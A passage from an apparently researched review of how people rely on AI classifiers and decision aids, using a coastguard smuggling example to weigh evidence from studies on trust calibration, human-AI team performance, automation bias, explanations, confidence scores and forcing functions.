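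On the strait, the overlap is probably much larger because the analyst and the classifier look at the same tracks. Kong and colleagues suggest training a machine to supply what people lack, even if this doesn't make the machine more accurate on its own. The coastguard could, for example, use a classifier that works from port records the analyst never opens. Showing the analyst which observations led to a flag might also help, if it reveals that the classifier has already counted the position gap.

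### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think researchers expect too much from trust calibration. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the fog as a storm approaches. A decision aid correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The recommendation's accuracy is little help in judging whether the hiker decided well.

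Benk and Sokol's argument depends on distinguishing small-world problems, where people can list the options and possible outcomes, from large-world problems, where they can't. Trust calibration assumes that somebody can check the machine's answer, that the person's goals don't change while using the machine, and that the options are fixed. Benk and Sokol say these assumptions often fail in medicine, law and personal decisions. Following a machine's advice is also only one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear or turned back. They object to Guo and colleagues' measure on the same grounds, saying it works only once somebody has defined the problem.

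Lee and See's idea of specificity already covers much of the hiker's case, because the hiker trusted the aid on safety when trust was warranted only on distance. The objection is stronger when an option is missing altogether. The analyst on the strait has been choosing between boarding a trawler and letting it go. The analyst could also follow it to its buyer and perhaps catch the whole ring, but would not discover that option by asking how often flags are right.

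Even so, an analyst considering whether to follow the trawler needs to know how likely it is to be smuggling. Trust calibration helps with that, even if it leaves out other things. Benk and Sokol accept it for well-defined problems but object to its use as a general standard. They also want machines to help people choose a strategy and structure the decision, but they offer no measure of whether such help works, and they concede that judging a decision by its process is difficult. Calibrated trust is a sensible goal for vessel flags, which inspectors can check by opening a hold. It is much less useful for deciding whether patrols are the best way to reduce smuggling, because the coastguard has no record of right and wrong answers to compare with the machine's.

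### Whose trust matters?

The analyst uses the flags but has little evidence for judging them. A collapse in their accuracy would be obvious. If flags were still right 47% of the time, ten empty boardings in a row would happen less than once in 500 runs of ten, so they would give the analyst good reason to suspect that something had changed. But a fall from 47% to 37% would take roughly 200 boardings to detect reliably.

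Until then, the analyst mostly has to trust the organisation that tested the classifier and put it into service. Lee and See separate trust in a particular person or machine from trust in the institutions behind it. For example, people trust engineers they have never met because engineers are educated and regulated. The testing body can earn that kind of trust by measuring the hit rate and false-alarm rate on a random sample and stating the test conditions. But its figures will not include this month's base rate or the harm done by a wrongful boarding.

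Those belong to the commander, who sees results from the whole strait and decides how many boats to send. Parasuraman and Riley use *abuse* for automation that designers and managers introduce without enough thought for its effect on the people who work with it, and they warn that it encourages both misuse and disuse. A standing order to board every flagged vessel could become an example. The order would suit a strait where one vessel in ten smuggles. If smuggling fell to one vessel in a hundred and the order stayed in force, the analyst would be misusing the classifier because of it, and the commander would be the one with both the figures and the authority to change it.

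The analyst is still best placed to judge exceptions, such as when the classifier flags a ferry that the harbour master has just diverted around a wreck. To judge them well, the analyst needs to know both the commander's threshold and the classifier's score, and needs permission to depart from either.

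## When do people rely on classifiers well, and when badly?

An analyst who may override the classifier's score can correct some of its mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments that bear on which happens more often.

### Comparing the team with its stronger member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well the two did together. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues put every comparison on one scale, called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction for small samples, it is

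*g* = (team's average score − comparison's average score) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. A *g* of 0.5 means that the team's average was half a standard deviation higher.

The human-machine teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the human or the machine alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, an organisation that cared only about the scores would have done better to use the stronger performer alone.

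The comparison is slightly unfair to teams, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be inflated by luck. If a person and a machine were equally good and each score was an average over 30 participants or runs, the higher score would overstate their ability by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect is negligible when one of them is clearly better.

The average combines two opposite results. Teams outperformed both the person and the AI alone where the person was better (*g* = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the decision often fell to the weaker judge. When the task was to choose among fixed options, as an analyst does when accepting or rejecting a flag, teams did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). They may have done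 better than either alone when writing or drawing something (0.19), but there were too few of these results to rule out zero.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, this time using AI agents to do the searching, reading and data extraction. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Again, teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons because most experiments never measured the AI alone, so they can't show whether people helped or hindered it.

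The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some errors probably got through. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the models tested are well behind current ones. Still, the findings were similar across two nearly separate bodies of research.

The 2024 finding that a weaker machine helps a stronger person is now less certain, because it did not clearly recur in the newer analysis. There, teams beat people by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was stronger.

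### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the 2024 pattern with an experiment that kept the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks. In one task people looked for fake hotel reviews, and in another they identified birds in photographs. The first three rows of the table give the results. The last two are calculated from them, assuming that the person's and the machine's errors were independent and that nobody found a correct answer that both had missed at first.

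| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Machine alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with machine | 69% | 90% |
| Cases with only one of them right: how often the team chose correctly | 60% | 86% |
| The same cases, if the team always sided with the stronger one | 69% | 61% |

With the birds, people chose between their own answer and the machine's far better than any fixed rule would have, but they would have done better on the hotel reviews by always following the machine.

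Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. That fits both results, but the tasks also differ in how easily people can check the classifier's answer. Someone who doubts it can look at a bird's beak again, but with a review they can only reread the same text, which a competent forger would have written to look genuine.

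### Knowing about AI

Familiarity with AI is a different kind of expertise from skill at the task. Horowitz and Kahn tested its effect in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft and first judged whether it was friendly or hostile from its wings, wing tips and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice that the instructions attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

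People with the least exposure to AI tended slightly to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little more exposure relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most exposure. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

The survey's measure mostly reflects contact with AI, such as using it or hearing about it. A short quiz on how AI works counted for a fifth of the score, because just 25 of the 9,000 participants answered it correctly. The survey therefore provides little evidence about people with real technical knowledge.

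In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey (2022). In the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, an estimated 8.3% of cadets' answers followed the AI's advice when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% of the public's.

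These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, exposure to AI and attitudes to it. Exposure to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so the study doesn't support the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. However, the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall with exposure, so it could have missed a curve that rises and then flattens, like the one in the larger survey.

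The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing between two answers would give. People who are guessing have little reason to stand by their first answer. Statistical adjustment helps account for this difference in skill, but it can't show what the public would have done if they had been able to tell the aircraft apart.

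Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure looks too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 1,560 trials with any AI advice, and their table has 1,592. The table therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, and to count people who kept that answer as having rejected the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the machine already agree.

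The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public's rates were nearly equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It might be in the field, where a tested system is usually better. In the experiment, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so the cadets were trusting whoever wrote the description.

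### Skill at the task

Trivia players are an unusual source of evidence on human-machine teams, but they are experts at their task and care about winning. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports two tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents. The agents were based on models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In one phase of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave its final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% that someone would have reached by always knowing which of the two agents to believe.

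These teams beat their AI partners even though the AI was stronger alone, contrary to the usual pattern in the 2024 analysis. The questions probably explain much of this, because their writers tried to make them hard for players and agents in different ways, so that each could cover the other's gaps. The players supplied cultural references and wordplay, while the agents supplied obscure facts. A coastguard analyst and a classifier that look at the same radar track complement each other much less.

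Teams that were strong at trivia tended to ignore the agents' correct suggestions, weak teams tended to accept wrong ones, and teams in the middle had the best balance between these two errors. With only nine teams, this is suggestive at most.

Evidence from professionals is mixed too. Kong and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and others, which found that AI predictions may not improve the work of expert radiologists. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes more encouraging research, in which experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones in a swarm from unreliable ones. This ability matters because one faulty drone can lower a pilot's trust in all the others. The type of participant made no detectable difference in the large 2024 analysis, but in the large 2026 analysis, people recruited through online work platforms gained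 less from AI than others did.

Skill seems to help people recognise when the machine is wrong, but it also seems to give them confidence in their own answer when the machine's is better. An expert's confidence does more harm as machines improve, because the machine is right in a larger share of disagreements with the expert.

### Mistakes that people see

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports some of the earliest experiments on how people respond to an automated aid's visible errors. University students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students initially assumed that the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. The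 explanation made students trust and rely on the aid more, even when that was unwarranted.

The students' expectations of computers belong to 2003, but the statistical trap they fell into is still there. Suppose a machine is right 85% of the time. The chance that it makes at least one mistake in its first five answers is

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

Most people who start using it will therefore see an early mistake, but they can learn very little from it. Exactly one mistake in five answers happens 39% of the time with this machine and 26% of the time with a machine that is right only 60% of the time. Someone unsure which machine they had should treat one mistake in the first five answers as weak evidence for the better one.

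The trivia players also reacted to the agents' mistakes. In another phase of the game, the agents could answer on their own, and a team could mute an agent for the rest of the game. Given only the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

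Muting agents generally helped. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have with their agents left on, and those teams achieved 79% of the largest possible gain. Of the muting decisions, 73% came later than the ideal moment and 18% came earlier. The early decisions came almost ten questions too soon on average in twenty-question games.

This need not contradict the experiments with the camouflaged soldier, where people gave up on good machines. Gor and colleagues worked out the ideal moment to mute each agent using perfect knowledge of how it would go on to perform. People could not know that an agent was bad until it had performed badly, so many late decisions were unavoidable. The early decisions look more like the students' reaction.

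People can also rely too much on a machine that makes very few mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking less can be sensible at first. Suppose a camera check uses 1 unit of resources and reliably exposes a wrong flag, which saves a wasted inspection that would use 20. At the strait's usual rate, where 53% of flags are wrong, each check saves 10.6 units on average. If only 2% were wrong, a check would save 0.4 units, less than it used, so the analyst would be right to stop checking. This becomes a problem if the classifier gets worse after everyone has stopped checking.

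*Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) cites an earlier estimate that aids improve performance when they are more than 70% reliable and interfere with it when they are less reliable. Monfort warns that this figure averages over very different studies. It also leaves out base rates and the consequences of errors. For example, the strait's flags are right 47% of the time, but following them still halves the expected loss.

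### Learning from results

People can learn how far to trust a machine if they see enough results. When the two agents in the trivia tournament disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first, rising to 75% over the rounds. Players also tended to draft the better agents first, though nobody had told them how good each one was. Each session lasted about two hours, with results arriving every few minutes.

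Learning was harder in an experiment on friendly fire. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested 24 people on a simulated rifle-mounted device that sends a laser signal towards a figure. If the figure is a friendly soldier, a transponder on the soldier's helmet replies. Without a reply, the device reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

How much a soldier should rely on a reading of "unknown" depends on how often friends' transponders fail. With 50 enemies and 50 friends, if 10 friends have broken transponders, the device reports 60 unknowns, of whom 83% are enemies. If 30 friends have broken transponders, it reports 80 unknowns, of whom 63% are enemies, so the soldier should want more evidence before firing.

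*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009) reports that participants who knew the device's true reliability adjusted their behaviour to it better than those who had to work it out for themselves. The researchers varied the reliability, calculated how willing to shoot a participant should have been at each level, and compared this with participants' behaviour, measured by the share of enemies and the share of friends they shot. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of the Canadian research programme behind the experiment, adds that participants had difficulty estimating the reliability.

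This experiment is old, but its age matters less than it would in a test of a real classifier, because the researchers set the device's reliability themselves. Its main weakness is that each group had only 12 people.

An analyst on the strait is in a worse position than the trivia players or the simulated soldiers. If officers board only flagged vessels, the analyst learns about the classifier's false alarms but not the smugglers it missed. The analyst could easily conclude that the classifier flags too many vessels, when its more serious fault might be that it misses smugglers.

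### When the target is rare

Relying on a classifier well is harder when the target is rare. In many laboratory tasks, both answers are common and the machine is wrong often enough for people to study its errors. In the aircraft experiment, half the advice was wrong by design. A person looking for something that turns up once in a hundred cases has few chances to see how the machine handles it.

Suppose one vessel in 100 is smuggling and the classifier has its usual hit rate and false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 vessels it flags 107, of which 8 are smugglers. Now suppose that these smugglers carry weapons, so that missing one costs 1,000 instead of 100, while an inspection still costs 20. The coastguard has three simple policies:

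| Policy | Inspections | Smugglers missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let every vessel go | 0 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Inspect flagged vessels | 107 | 2 | 4,140 |
| Inspect every vessel | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

Inspecting the flagged vessels is clearly the best of the three options. But about 93% of those inspections find nothing, and a new analyst has a 46% chance of finding nothing in the first ten. If analysts who start that way react as the students looking for camouflaged soldiers did, many will stop relying on the classifier, even though they should follow it.

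By contrast, if one vessel in ten smuggles, ten failures in a row would be good grounds for suspicion. An analyst who sees only the failures can't tell which of the two situations applies, and needs to know roughly how common smuggling is.

Rarity also makes it difficult to learn when to overrule the classifier, because analysts seldom see the cases it misses. In the strait with one smuggler per hundred vessels, 2 of the 893 vessels the classifier leaves unflagged are smugglers. An analyst who opened 20 of those tracks at random each day would come across a missed smuggler about once every three weeks, and would need to recognise it without anyone boarding the vessel.

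### Being able to check the answer

People's ability to check a particular answer explains more of these results than their general attitudes to machines do. People improved on the machine's results with birds, which they could look at again, and with trivia, where they could compare an answer with the clues. They made the results worse with hotel reviews, where they had little to go on. The same explanation fits Fok and Weld's example of a machine that is useful despite being right only 10% of the time.

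The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The aircraft experiment had harder rounds, in which one feature was hidden and nobody could check the advice against the picture, but Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out when they counted how often people followed wrong advice. Being able to check the advice also isn't enough by itself. In the easier rounds, the screen showed all the information needed, and members of the public still followed wrong advice in nearly a fifth of the trials that contained it. Checking takes time and some skill, and those participants had only seconds and had scored no better than chance during practice.

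People may also treat an agent's agreement as a check on their answer when it isn't one. In the trivia tournament, teams that started with a wrong answer shared by one of their agents failed to take up the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues put the overall rate of missed help at 3.9%. The two percentages may not have comparable bases, but the difference is large. When both agents agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one in more than 10% of cases, compared with 1.7% overall.

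Agreement between sources is good evidence when they reach their answers independently. Agents based on the same language model may share its mistakes, in which case a second agent's agreement adds little evidence.

Confidence scores were of little use for settling disagreements in the tournament. Decisions based on them were right 52.3% of the time, though teams seldom relied on them. Each agent's designers set its scores in their own way, so 93% from one agent could not be compared with 87% from another.

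Explanations helped more when they gave people something to verify. Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer if the agent's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But players were also drawn to explanations that only contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question were better signs that the answer was correct. An explanation can therefore help people check an answer, but it can also give the impression that the answer has already been checked. That may be one reason the large analyses disagree. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no detectable difference, while in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people alone.

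### Too much reliance or too little?

Several of these experiments found that people relied on the machine too little, although most public concern is about people who accept its output without question. Trivia teams missed good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. Of the experiments discussed earlier, the one that Kong and colleagues reanalysed also showed too little reliance on a language model. The law-school experiment showed slightly too much, but this did little damage.

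Some of this reluctance comes from people's tendency to favour their own opinion, whether the alternative comes from a person or a machine. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants an X-ray screening task with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants largely neglected both advisers. In the aircraft experiment, cadets changed 6.5% of their answers after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst.

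The design of the experiments probably exaggerates how much people under-rely on classifiers, because people who have to give a first answer may cling to it. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first answer and only 4 showed the case and the advice together. On the watch floor, the classifier's flag is usually the reason the analyst opens the track, so the analyst has no earlier opinion to defend. Reliance could easily be higher there than in the laboratory.

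Most of these experiments also don't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. An analyst on the strait makes this error whenever a smuggler passes unexamined because the classifier didn't flag it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not measure such errors. A participant who receives advice on every aircraft can't make them.

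### From the laboratory to the watch floor

Unlike professional analysts, cadets, trivia champions and online workers work short shifts, lose only a few points for a mistake, and won't have to explain in court why they ignored the computer. The cadets will at least become officers, but they volunteered in return for bonus marks in a course, and 293 of the 529 invited did not complete the survey.

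The averages in the large analyses are poor forecasts for any one task, because the tasks varied so much. In both analyses, more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. A coastguard that removed its analysts because of *g* = −0.35 would be making a mistake if they were like the bird-watchers. It would also be a mistake to keep them because of the trivia tournament.

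Some findings are more likely to carry over because they rest on arithmetic as well as behaviour. Rare targets will produce long runs of false alarms in any strait. A person who is much less accurate than the classifier and has no separate information will usually make decisions less accurate by overruling it. Other findings, such as the effect of familiarity with AI and the balance between too much reliance and too little, depend heavily on the people and the setting. The effects of remedies vary just as much. Raees and Papangelis counted seven interventions that improved appropriate reliance, five that made it worse and six that had no clear effect.

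The coastguard could compare the accuracy of the analyst alone, the classifier alone and the two together on vessels whose contents it knows. To distinguish reliably between 85% and 82% accuracy, it would need about 2,400 vessels in each of two separate groups, or fewer if the analyst and the classifier were tested on the same vessels. The vessels would also have to come from random boardings, because other boardings could leave out the smugglers that the classifier missed, and an analyst could help most with those.

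## What makes people's reliance more accurate?

If the coastguard's test showed that the analyst was overruling the classifier in the wrong cases, the coastguard could try several remedies. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) sorts them into three groups: giving people information such as a confidence score, making them think before they accept an answer, and building their skill at working with the machine. Some remedies change how much people trust the machine without helping them tell when it is right.

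### Showing confidence

A score lets the analyst tell strong flags from weak ones, whereas a bare flag looks the same for every vessel above the threshold. Suppose 60 of the strait's 170 flagged vessels have scores above 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are smugglers, compared with 32 of the other 110 (29%).

Whether the scores help depends on the costs. At the usual threshold of 20%, both groups are worth inspecting, so the analyst does the same with or without the scores. If a wrongful boarding also brings complaints and compensation, the threshold rises to about 43%. Boarding a smuggler then saves 80 and boarding an honest vessel costs 60:

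- Boarding all 170 flagged vessels saves (80 × 80) − (90 × 60) = 1,000.
- Boarding only the 60 with high scores saves (48 × 80) − (12 × 60) = 3,120.

This works only if vessels with high scores are smugglers more often than those with low scores. Gor and colleagues point out that modern neural networks are often wrong when their confidence is high. They also cite a 2020 medical study in which diagnoses were more accurate when the machine showed its confidence, but in their own trivia tournament the scores were of little use to players.

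### Explaining the output

Explanations are supposed to let people check the machine's reasoning and catch its mistakes. Fok and Weld reviewed experiments in which explanations made teams more accurate than people working alone, but found none in which explanations made teams more accurate than the machine alone. People may have understood the machine better, or they may just have accepted more of its answers.

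A recent trial with radiologists looks more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked alone. The others received a diagnosis from GPT-4, now an old language model, as a bare answer, as a ranked list of five possibilities, or with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the unaided group and 7.2 points higher than those given bare answers.

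However, part of that lead came from better advice. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only an answer. When its diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time without, so seeing the reasoning did little to help them notice mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for reasoning after adjusting statistically for GPT-4's errors. The advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 had got right in every format or wrong in every format, though this also removed many cases where the format could have made a difference.

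The ranked list was the worst at exposing mistakes. Radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion 63% of the time when the accompanying explanation was correct and 80% when it wasn't. In an earlier study by Lehner and colleagues, specialists accepted fewer false findings when they had to list alternatives themselves. The tasks were very different, but coming up with an alternative may take more thought than reading one.

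A 2023 trial published in *JAMA* set a harsher test by including an AI model that was deliberately and systematically biased. Clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 saw predictions alone. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With explanations, accuracy still fell by about nine points, even though the explanations showed that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

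In studies of skin and brain images, explanations of the AI's output improved clinicians' accuracy slightly or not at all. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but did not raise accuracy further. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that explanations raised accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, although 20 of the 76 dermatologists became less accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy went from 87.7% with AI alone to 88.5% with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

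The effort of checking may explain much of this unevenness. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that explanations sometimes helped people reject wrong answers. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), across five studies with 731 participants, explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work.

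An analyst watching the strait would have to go through the whole track again to check a coloured map of the features behind a score. A note that the vessel stopped broadcasting at 02:10, linked to that minute of radar, takes a few seconds to check. A picture of a similar trawler that turned out to be smuggling might make the analyst more likely to accept a wrong score. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people relied more on wrong recommendations when explanations included examples, even though the examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret.

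### Disclosing limits

Designers can tell people in advance where the machine tends to fail, instead of explaining each answer. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) with 418 members of the British public and an AI that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin. Before starting, one group received only basic information. Three others also saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's output, even though the skin was the same.

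Participants then rated how much they trusted each of 15 predictions and how accurate they thought it was. Ventura and colleagues compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's actual performance. The group that saw the demonstration differed significantly from the group with basic information on three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no detectable difference.

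Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. Each participant received one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, while the introduction added about 3%. But some of that gap comes from how calibration error is calculated. Suppose everyone rated their trust at 70%, and the AI was right 70% of the time in one set and 50% in another. The calibration error would be zero in the first set and 20 points in the second, even if nobody had noticed a difference between them. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction added 5.4%.

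Participants made no decisions about the skin, so the experiment can't show whether disclosing limits improves reliance. Their trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were correct.

### Scoring a machine like an analyst

American intelligence agencies already have rules for judging whether a human analyst's report deserves trust. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required an official to ensure that finished intelligence is timely, objective and drawn from all available sources. Intelligence Community Directive 203, in its 2015 version, sets nine standards for the work. An analyst should:

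1. describe the quality and credibility of the sources
2. express and explain uncertainty
3. separate evidence from assumptions and judgements
4. analyse alternatives
5. address the customer's needs and the implications
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain how a judgement changes or repeats earlier ones
8. make accurate judgements
9. use visual information where it helps

Blasch and colleagues proposed in 2019 that AI systems should meet the same standards. Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, turned the proposal into a checklist, MAST, that gives a system 0 to 3 points on each standard. A program for summarising reports scores well on the third standard if it links each summary to its source reports, and badly on the fourth if it never offers a second reading of ambiguous material. On the strait, the second standard would require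 the classifier to describe a flag that is right 47% of the time as having "roughly even odds", the 2019 paper's phrase for probabilities between 45% and 55%. "Probable smuggler" would be too strong, because "probable" starts at 55%.

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) tested the MAST checklist on professionals in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*. They built two versions of each of two tools, one designed to score high on MAST and the other to score low. Blasch and Sung, who helped create MAST, were among the researchers.

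The first tool compared the photo on a traveller's identity document with a picture supposedly taken at the airport. The low version gave only the answer "same" or "different". The high version also showed its confidence, checked whether the document had expired, and included a page about the people whose pictures had trained the algorithm. The participants were 146 security officers at three airports, and half used each version. They judged 80 pairs of faces, giving their own judgement before they saw the machine's answer. The difficult half of the pairs came mostly from a database of siblings.

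The second tool summarised documents for 23 intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security. They had about an hour to find the cause of a terrorist threat in a fictional city and write a 250-word report. Some documents pointed to plausible but false causes. The high version let analysts open the original documents and see how topics were related. Four researchers scored the reports against the true answer.

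| | High version | Low version | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' trust, first questionnaire | 4.62 | 4.18 | Unlikely |
| Officers' trust, second questionnaire | 4.26 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Officers' accuracy | 77% | 75% | Yes |
| Officers' average response time | 13.3 seconds | 11.3 seconds | Unlikely |
| Analysts' trust, first questionnaire | 5.11 | 4.42 | Yes |
| Analysts' report score | 2.82 | 3.33 | Yes |

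The extra features may still have helped the officers. A calculation from the published averages shows that their result is compatible with anything from a tiny loss of accuracy to a gain of about four and a half points. The analysts' result is even less conclusive because there were so few of them, and Salehi and colleagues suspect that some misread a chart in the high version.

People who gave a tool high scores on the MAST checklist also tended to say they trusted it. This suggests the checklist measures something close to trust, but the same people gave both sets of ratings after the same session, so a general liking for the tool could have raised both.

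### Why more trust is no proof of better reliance

The airport experiment shows how trust can rise without good reason. Officers rated the high version 2.82 out of 4 on the accuracy standard and the low version 2.42, although both used the same face-matching algorithm. The algorithm was right on about 60% of the difficult pairs and more than 95% of the easy ones, or roughly 78% overall. With either version, officers did about as well as the algorithm would have alone.

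Even when people act on their extra trust, they gain little if they follow the machine more often in every kind of case. In the earlier example, an analyst and a machine disagree on 290 of 1,000 vessels, and the machine is right in 170 of those cases. If a new display leads the analyst to side with the machine in ten more of every hundred disagreements, whether it is right or wrong, the analyst gains 17 correct answers and loses 12, which raises accuracy by half a percentage point. If the machine is right in only 120 of the 290, the same shift toward the machine lowers accuracy by half a percentage point.

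Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether trust matched the tools' performance. They could check this for the face-matching tool by counting how often officers switched to right and wrong answers. The document tool makes no single recommendation to accept or reject, so its effect on reliance is harder to measure.

### Judging first, or waiting

Several remedies, which psychologists call *cognitive forcing functions*, interrupt the person before they can accept the machine's answer, without adding any information. Doctors use similar devices, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of the machine's competence.

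They asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on three questions out of twelve. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, in one version with a message when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- *Judgement first*: participants answered, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
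- *Forced pause*: the advice appeared after 30 seconds.
- *Advice on demand*: participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing cut the share of wrong advice that people followed from 64% to 48%, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who saw no AI advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and the message about uncertainty made no clear difference.

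Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that participants got about 72% of those questions right when they saw the advice immediately and 67% with forcing. A gain of 19 points on wrong advice and a loss of 5 on right advice cancel out when about one in five of the AI's answers is wrong. If the AI were wrong only once in twenty and people reacted the same way, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points. These figures are rough because the difference in overall accuracy was well within chance.

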